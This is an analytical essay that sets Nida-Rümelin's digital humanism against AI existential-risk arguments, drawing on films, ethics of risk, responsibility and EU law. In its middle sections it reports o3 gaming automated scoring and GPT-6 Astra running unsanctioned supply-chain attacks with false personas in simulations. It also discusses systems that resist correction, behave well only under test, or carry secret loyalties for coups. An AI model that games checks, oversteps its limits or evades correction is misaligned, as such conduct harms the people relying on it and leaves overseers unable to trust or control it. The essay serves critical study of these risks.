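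They also treat Ava's indifference to the two deaths as proof that it has no consciousness, which is a bad inference, since some human murderers feel no remorse either. But even if they are right about Ava, following their moral that people should not project feelings onto machines would have saved only Caleb. Nathan had no such illusions about what he had built, and Ava killed him too. A film is no evidence that anything like this will happen, but in their reading a machine with no mind deceives and kills people to get free, and they don't seem to find that incoherent.

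### VIKI and the sum

In *I, Robot*, the household robots confine people to their homes and shoot those who fight back. The culprit is VIKI, the manufacturer's central software. VIKI explains that humans wage wars and poison the earth, so that protecting humanity requires sacrificing some humans and some freedoms. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld see this as utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that tells people to maximise total welfare, running as a program. The program assigns a value v to each possible outcome and a probability p to each outcome given an action, and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

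EV(action) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Take a town of 1,000 people, and let the value of an outcome be the number of survivors. If VIKI leaves people free, there is a 10% chance of a war that kills 200 of them. If it locks everyone up, there is no war, but five people die resisting.

- Leave them free: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 800 = 980
- Lock them up: 1 × 995 = 995

So locking people up gets the higher score. An engineer could try to fix this by giving freedom some value, say by counting each locked-up survivor as 0.98. The lock-up then scores 975.1, which is less than freedom scores. But if the war would kill 500 people instead of 200, freedom scores 950 and the lock-up is ahead again. As long as a life in confinement counts for something, a large enough danger will always make the lock-up score higher.

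Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject the whole procedure. Their principle of non-comparability forbids trading one person's life or basic rights against benefits to others. Doctors must try to save an injured motorcyclist even if his organs would save several other patients, and a judge may not convict an innocent person to deter crime. The principle draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A person may accept hardship now for their own benefit later, but nobody may impose it on them for someone else's benefit, because the loss and the gain then fall to different people. In the example, this rules out locking people up, whatever the result of the calculation.

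They conclude that VIKI has a false ethics. On Bostrom's account, VIKI has a badly specified goal. His account covers more cases, because a machine that takes over the planet to calculate pi isn't following any ethics. Giving the machine better principles might not be enough. VIKI was supposed to obey Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction, but it says that its understanding of the laws has evolved. A rule against violating rights would also have to define a violation, and a mistake in that definition could be as bad as a mistake in the value function.

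Still, Nida-Rümelin's criticism of optimisation is more useful to the existential-risk writers than either side seems to notice. The agent that counts its paperclips forever is dangerous because it maximises. A system that stopped counting at "probably 32" would have no use for more resources. If Nida-Rümelin is right that optimisation is the wrong model of good decisions, that is also a reason not to build powerful optimisers.

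### Faulty tools

A defender of Nida-Rümelin could grant nearly all of this. He and Weidenfeld describe the computer as a tool, far more complex than a shovel but without desires or beliefs. If a tool does harm, it is faulty or someone has misused it, and people can repair it, restrict it or throw it away, as they have done with boilers and aircraft. Talking as if the tool were an enemy with a will of its own distracts people from ordinary engineering and from whoever is responsible. I think this is his best reply, and it fits his confidence in human reason.

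But it works only as long as people can still make the correction. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe a real case in which an insurance employee entered the wrong kind of policy. The company's software then debited the customer for weeks and later sent legal threats, although nobody at the company wanted this. The customer stopped it by revoking the direct debit and finally reaching a person on the phone. The software had no will to resist him, but it also could not anticipate what he would do. Even VIKI can be corrected in the end, but only because the heroes have a device that can switch it off at once and a friendly robot to help them.

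Bostrom gives two reasons why correction might fail with a more capable system. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from correcting it, and its good behaviour in testing is weak evidence that it is safe. A system built to calculate decimals of pi may cooperate while cooperation produces more decimals, and stop once it calculates that getting rid of people would produce more. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here the first clear failure might come too late to correct the system.

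Russell thinks this is solvable. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, he analysed a simple off-switch game in which a robot doesn't know whether its planned action is good for the human. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the human decide, and the human stops it exactly when the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So a robot that is unsure about the human's wishes has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason disappears if the robot is certain of its objective, and it weakens if the human often judges badly.

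This result is encouraging for the tool view, since it means people can make a machine correctable without giving it a mind or moral judgement. But they have to build that correctability in, because a machine without a mind isn't automatically correctable.

### What current systems do

There is good evidence that current systems pursue a score by means their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on runs in which OpenAI's model o3 worked on programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of 128 runs. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in under 1% of more than 1,000 runs. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of these, o3 was supposed to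 write a fast program but instead found and returned the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed. When METR asked o3 whether users wanted this kind of behaviour, it said no, so the problem wasn't simply that the model lacked information about people's wishes.

Newer models have overstepped in more worrying ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its release. The testers asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, in an environment simulated by other language models. GPT-6 Astra invented false personas and used them to slip harmful code into open-source software within the simulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, it carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations and conducted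 unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, so we can infer little from this rate about how often the public version would do this. But the institute ran the tests because AI systems had already attacked real targets outside the bounds of an evaluation.

The AI Security Institute also tests how much damage a model could do. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also points out that no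 security team was watching, the safeguards were off and a setup error gave the model a head start.

None of these models took over anything, and the developers could still switch the model off in every test. The tool view is still defensible, but it is harder to defend than it was in 2018, because people could safely leave a faulty tool running when it was bad at everything outside its task, but not when it can break into networks by itself.

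### Small probabilities and vast stakes

Some existential-risk writers argue that even a tiny chance of extinction should outweigh almost everything else. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ future human lives are possible on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

This is VIKI's calculation with larger numbers, and Nida-Rümelin has principled grounds for rejecting it. If vast stakes could justify anything, they could justify locking people up to prevent a one-in-a-billion catastrophe. But the argument about goals doesn't depend on this calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is by far the most likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and a person can object to building it for that reason without being a consequentialist.

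### What his own ethics of risk implies

Nida-Rümelin worked on technological risk long before he wrote about AI. In a lecture of January 2006, *Rationale Risiko-Kriterien für Hochtechnologien?* ("Rational risk criteria for high technologies?"), he said that euphorics and apocalyptics dominate the early debate about a new technology. His examples were nuclear power and genetic engineering, and he thought the two sides of the nuclear debate were about equally irrational. In *Digital Humanism* he applied the same division to AI. It may describe such debates well, but it can't show that a particular warning is irrational. In the 2006 lecture he also mentions the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who gave up his enthusiasm for nuclear power because a plutonium economy could spread nuclear weapons.

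His main point in the lecture is that the total amount of risk isn't all that matters. A healthy middle-aged person has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year. Adding one in a million raises that by only 1%, and risk studies had put the added risk of living near a reactor at about that level. Across 80 million Germans, it comes to 80 deaths a year. If people knew which 80 would die for some economic advantage, the law would not allow it. He concludes that one also has to ask who bears the risk, who benefits, and whether any individual faces more risk than they can reasonably be expected to accept.

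Nida-Rümelin, Schulenburg and Rath develop this approach in *Risikoethik* ("Ethics of risk", 2012), which takes account of individual rights and justice and connects the ethics of risk with social contract theory.

The approach is quite demanding when applied to AI. The whole world would bear a risk of extinction, while a few companies and their customers would get much of the benefit. If the chance of extinction were 1% a year, it would raise a healthy middle-aged person's annual risk of death about a hundredfold. It's hard to see how anyone who worries about a 1% increase in that risk could accept this, however large the benefits to others. On this view, strict limits follow from the rights of people alive now, without any appeal to 10¹⁶ future lives.

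The case is less clear at a risk of one in a million a year. The expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 8,000 a year, but in almost every year nobody would die, so there are no 8,000 victims to whom the law owes protection. His argument about the 80 Germans relies on it being practically certain that some people will die.

Consent to an extinction risk is also hard to obtain. Nida-Rümelin says that requiring everyone's consent would end all technological development, because someone would always refuse. He leaves some choices to consumers and others to democratic institutions. Nobody can opt out of extinction by not buying a product, so decisions about such a risk would belong to the institutions. But one country's parliament can hardly consent for people in other countries.

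He doesn't always favour restriction. In the lecture he complains that demands for state guarantees of safety tempt politicians into overly restrictive laws, and he opposed a categorical ban on therapeutic cloning. But in *Digital Humanism*, he and Weidenfeld are willing to hold back fully autonomous cars unless their use respects basic rights, and they argue that driver assistance could deliver all the safety benefits. Someone could similarly argue that narrower AI systems under human control might provide most of the benefits of AI with much less risk.

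Whether he would support such limits therefore depends mostly on how likely he thinks a takeover is. In 2006 he insisted that risk is objective at its core and that rational estimates start from frequencies. He reported that American students had put annual US deaths from smoking at 2,400, when the real figure was about 150,000. There are no such frequencies for a machine takeover, which may be one reason he doesn't take it seriously. But there were hardly any for reactor meltdowns when engineers first estimated their probability, so they had to work it out from the ways the parts could fail.

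## Human misuse, concentrated power and responsibility

The danger that Nida-Rümelin does take seriously is that people will misuse the technology and then treat the machine as the one who decided.

### Why responsibility stays with people

In chapter 4 of *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that people are free and responsible because they can weigh reasons and act on the result, which isn't fixed in advance. In his bidt article, Nida-Rümelin adds that responsibility presupposes some degree of self-determination. He thinks machines can't weigh reasons, so they can't be responsible for anything. He concludes that responsibility stays with the people who make and use them.

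That conclusion also depends on the premise that a human decision lies behind what the machine does. An earthquake can't weigh reasons either, but it doesn't follow that some person is responsible for the damage. Chapter 9 traces what a self-driving car does in a crash to decisions made earlier, when lawmakers wrote the rules and the manufacturer programmed the car. Nobody decides anything in the second before the crash. Even if the software learns, people choose the training examples and settle which answers count as correct.

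He also thinks responsibility grows with technology. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* he calls this paradoxical, presumably because one might expect automation to reduce people's responsibility. But it makes sense if responsibility depends on what a person can bring about, since a manager who approves faulty software may wrong many more customers than a clerk who mishandles a contract.

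### Electronic persons

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would be responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. The Commission never proposed this, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems don't need legal personality.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject the idea because a person with duties must also have rights, and they see nothing in a robot that could have rights. They also fear that stretching the concept of human dignity to cover machines will weaken it. Their example is Sophia, a robot with a female face that received Saudi citizenship in 2017. Sophia could appear unveiled, though Saudi women could not.

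This is a good argument against declaring that robots have dignity, but the Parliament was suggesting something more modest, a legal status like that of a company, which courts can order to pay even though it has no consciousness. Nida-Rümelin's worry about evasion gives him a better argument. A robot owns nothing, so its victims could collect only what somebody had set aside for it, and a manufacturer could limit its own losses by setting aside too little. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but those work just as well if the robot isn't a legal person.

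### The responsibility gap

*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* begins with two crashes from 2016. A self-driving Google car collided with a bus, and a Tesla on autopilot had a fatal collision with a lorry. Google accepted part of the responsibility, while Tesla emphasised that its customers had to take responsibility. Philosophers such as Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow had already suspected that in some cases nobody is responsible. People are normally responsible for what they control or can at least foresee, and nobody fully controls or foresees what a learning system will do.

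Chapter 9 faces a difficulty because developers now train many systems by letting them try things and scoring the results, so nobody picks out the correct answers one by one. The system may then reach a high score in a way that nobody thought of, as o3 did when it returned the answer its scorer had already computed. Still, people can foresee that a system will be unpredictable, and they have to take precautions for that reason, just as a zookeeper has to check the lock because he doesn't know what an escaped tiger will do.

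In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) give a more detailed answer without using the term "responsibility gap". They assume that self-driving cars will crash less than human drivers, and ask who should be held responsible for the remaining crashes.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that manufacturers' liability should be limited, because full liability might make self-driving cars too risky to develop, which would lead to more deaths. They make an exception for a company that knowingly sells a dangerous car, as Ford did with the Pinto. They also consider the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the US, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. They reply that this doesn't sacrifice the few for the many as long as the cars don't raise anyone's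 risk, as judged beforehand. Seat belts occasionally kill people too, but it was still in those people's interest to have them.

Next they consider whether the user should have a duty to watch the road and intervene. This is fair only if the user has a real chance of preventing the crash. Cars in Germany had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If a self-driving car has one every 2 million kilometres, hardly anyone with nothing else to do will stay alert for it. It would be a kind of defamation for the state to blame such a person for a death.

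In the long term, they would prefer all users to share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, since all of them knowingly take part in a risky practice. They don't want the user whose car crashes to bear the whole cost, because that user did the same as everyone else and was just unlucky.

If a million cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, with one accident per 2 million kilometres, there will be 7,500 accidents a year. At an average of €40,000 per accident, the total cost is €300 million, or €300 per car. Nobody has to foresee any particular crash to predict that total.

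This closes the financial gap. If the manufacturer was careful and the owner kept the car in good order, nobody is to blame for the death, which is probably the right result. But the solution depends on many similar accidents and a surviving society to pay for them. It can't cover a catastrophe that happens at most once, where responsible people would have to prevent the risk or refuse to take it.

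### A contract nobody decided on

Chapter 7 describes a smaller failure, a wrongly entered insurance policy, which shows what Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld fear from companies. The company's software enforced a contract that the customer had never signed. They are most interested in the letters and notices, which gave the impression that somebody had decided to send them, although the company later admitted that nobody had.

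They warn that if human decision-makers disappear from the economy, people will be at the mercy of an anonymous network of software, for which there is "no human responsibility at all". This seems to contradict the claim that responsibility always stays with people. The two claims are consistent if the people who ought to answer for something can differ from the people customers can reach. The insurer's managers ought to have answered for the software all along, even if customers could not reach them.

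Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think the big technology companies systematically avoid responsibility. They say customers with a problem ask other customers in online forums, while the company stays behind a wall of "organized irresponsibility". They describe these companies as a global oligopoly, too dominant for competition to change their behaviour, and think new laws are needed to change it.

The preface extends the worry to states. It contrasts an American strategy, driven by markets and marketing, with a Chinese one that serves to control citizens and stabilise autocratic power. It suggests that a third, more humane strategy might come from Europe, but admits that nobody yet has a clear idea of it. The contrast is a bit too neat, because American intelligence agencies have made extensive use of data that companies collected for commercial reasons, and China has very successful internet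 companies of its own. An alternative to both models would need to guard against companies and governments working together.

### His remedies and EU law

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld make three proposals. Companies should say whether a customer is dealing with a person or a program, and mark letters and emails that software has written. Everyone should have a basic human right to speak to a human being. Lawmakers should redefine product liability so that companies can't push responsibility for their products onto customers. EU law now partly meets each proposal.

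Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It imposes no general duty to label business letters written by software. The Act doesn't cover simple programs that only follow rules written by people, so it might not apply to the insurer's software.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention in some cases where a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Newer rules on financial services sold at a distance, which member states have had to apply since June 2026, let customers dealing with a chatbot ask for a human before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. These newer rules are close to what Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want, but they cover only one industry.

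The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that develops after the sale through an update or learning. That deals with part of the responsibility gap. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the insurance customer still couldn't use it to recover his purely financial loss.

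The liability proposal is in some tension with the 2014 article, in which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argued for limiting the manufacturer's liability. This is probably because they were discussing cars that save lives, which automated customer service doesn't do.

### Deception and chatbots

In a guest article for the newspaper *Die Welt*, Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter of the Humanistic University Berlin called chatbots like ChatGPT "large, highly effective plagiarism machines without source citations". According to bidt's summary, their two main ethical worries were that ChatGPT gives a single answer, which users may think is the only relevant one, and that it reproduces any bias in its data. They wanted more transparency about the data and more critical users. The complaint about sources is less applicable now that chatbots often search the web and link to what they find. The worry about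 single answers is still relevant, because a link at the end of a confident answer doesn't show the reader the alternatives.

In chapters 13 and 14 of the book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that communication depends on people being truthful and trusting each other, and that deception depends on this too, since a lie works only where most people are honest. In 2018 they thought most people online still were. On their view, a chatbot has no intentions, so it can't strictly speaking lie. The liar is the party that uses bots to sway voters or the dating site that uses them to attract members.

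They also expected people to recognise chatbots. In 2017, Weidenfeld unmasked one called Millie within a five-minute test, after it ignored two questions and started talking about television. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a human character. The judges took the model for the human 73% of the time. The case for labels is therefore stronger than it was when the book came out. Chatbots that are harder to detect also weaken the reassurance about honest majorities, because one dishonest person can now run thousands of convincing accounts.

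The German Ethics Council's opinion *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and machine", March 2023) addresses some of the same questions. Nida-Rümelin was vice-chair at the time, but the opinion is the whole Council's. The Council asks whether handing a task to a machine expands or reduces people's ability to act and to be authors of their lives, and it examines this in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Like him, it holds that only people can bear moral responsibility.

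The Council goes further than the book in two ways. It suggests a European communication platform under public-service rules as an alternative to private platforms. It also discusses automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. This is a problem for the right to reach a human, since the person on the phone may just read out the machine's recommendation.

### Coups and gradual disempowerment

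Some existential-risk writers are as worried about powerful people as Nida-Rümelin is. In *The danger is us humans not AI*, Walther (2025) quotes a *Nature* interview in which the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns that whoever controls very advanced AI will have huge power. "Democracy is about sharing power," Bengio says, and he calls it a dictatorship if a few people hold all of it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could make these helpers unnecessary. A head of state could replace them with systems that are loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or the government later uses. Or a small group could have sole access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as hacking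 and strategic planning.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe the same loss in their chapter on *RoboCop*. Alex, a policeman with a mostly robotic body, is slower than the robots because he considers whether it is right to shoot. The company treats this as a defect and has his robotic parts take over in combat. Nida-Rümelin's belief that machines can't weigh reasons strengthens the argument about coups, because replacing soldiers with machines would then remove everyone who might have refused an order on moral grounds.

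Nida-Rümelin's remedies wouldn't do much to prevent a coup. Product liability doesn't deter someone who expects to control the courts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check systems for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can still accept the first proposal, because building in a refusal, like fitting a safety catch, doesn't require the machine to have a conscience.

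*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is closer to the warning about an economy without human decision-makers. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people are less able to make them do it. People could end up permanently powerless even if nobody plans it and no AI seizes power, and even though each replacement may be sensible by itself.

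The insurance customer could stop his payments, and the company needed his money. This is a small example of the power that Kulveit and colleagues think people will lose. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want to give such customers a person to talk to. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that a company with human decision-makers will lose business to one without them. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI may decide, taxing the revenue it generates and strengthening democratic institutions. A right to reach a human helps against this competitive pressure only if that person has the authority to change something and the company's competitors have to pay for such staff too.

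The two sides also disagree about work, since Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld don't expect mass unemployment. They calculate that if productivity doubled in a decade and output grew by only half, a quarter of the work would disappear (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). They would respond with shorter hours, more education and sabbaticals, and they oppose an unconditional basic income because it would divide society into people who work and people who don't. If they are right that most people will keep working, those people will keep much of their bargaining power. But a forecast based on productivity figures from before 2018 is weak evidence about the effects of systems that can do most office work.

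### A moratorium

In March 2023 more than 1,100 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, lists prominent technologists and AI researchers among them. A year later, London Speaker Bureau asked Nida-Rümelin whether the world needed a moratorium until all ethical questions had been clarified. Such a moratorium would last much longer than six months, because philosophers still disagree about many ethical questions. The bureau's written summary doesn't give his reply.

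The best guide to his view is the book's afterword, where he and Weidenfeld write that digital humanism does not aim to slow technological progress, and that they hope to speed up human progress by digital means. This makes him unlikely to support a general moratorium, but it doesn't rule out stopping a particular use, as their conditions for fully autonomous cars show. They also take nuclear power in Germany and elsewhere as a warning that people who dismiss critical objections may end up losing the whole technology, so they see restrictions partly as a way to keep a technology acceptable.

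Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, took a clearer position in an interview with TUM (2023). He agreed with the letter that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable and harmless. But he thought a pause wouldn't help with this and that nobody could enforce it worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the lack of an enforceable treaty is a reason for governments to negotiate one. Nida-Rümelin's trust in human reason could support either side, since agreeing to stop would also be a use of reason.

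### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gasser also made the common complaint that the letter drew attention away from AI issues that deserved it more. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says that panic about existential risk distracts from algorithmic bias and threats to privacy, and blames wealthy donors for spreading that panic. Science Media Center's *AGI und Alignment* (2023) records the same complaint in the German debate, where the neglected problems were said to include the market power of a few companies. By December 2023, its editors thought that people could discuss superintelligence without being accused of distracting from such problems.

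Nida-Rümelin doesn't make the complaint in the book with Weidenfeld, the Vienna essay or the bidt article. He says that people can avoid responsibility by crediting machines with agency, which is a claim about whom people blame, not about how much attention they have. Someone could worry about extinction every day and still hold the heads of AI companies responsible for it, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

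Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

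This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but weaker evidence about governments and funders. Reading a few headlines is different from years of news coverage. A person can also easily worry about two things at once, while a parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. To find out whether the extinction debate has displaced work on bias or market power, researchers would have to look at legislative agendas and research budgets.
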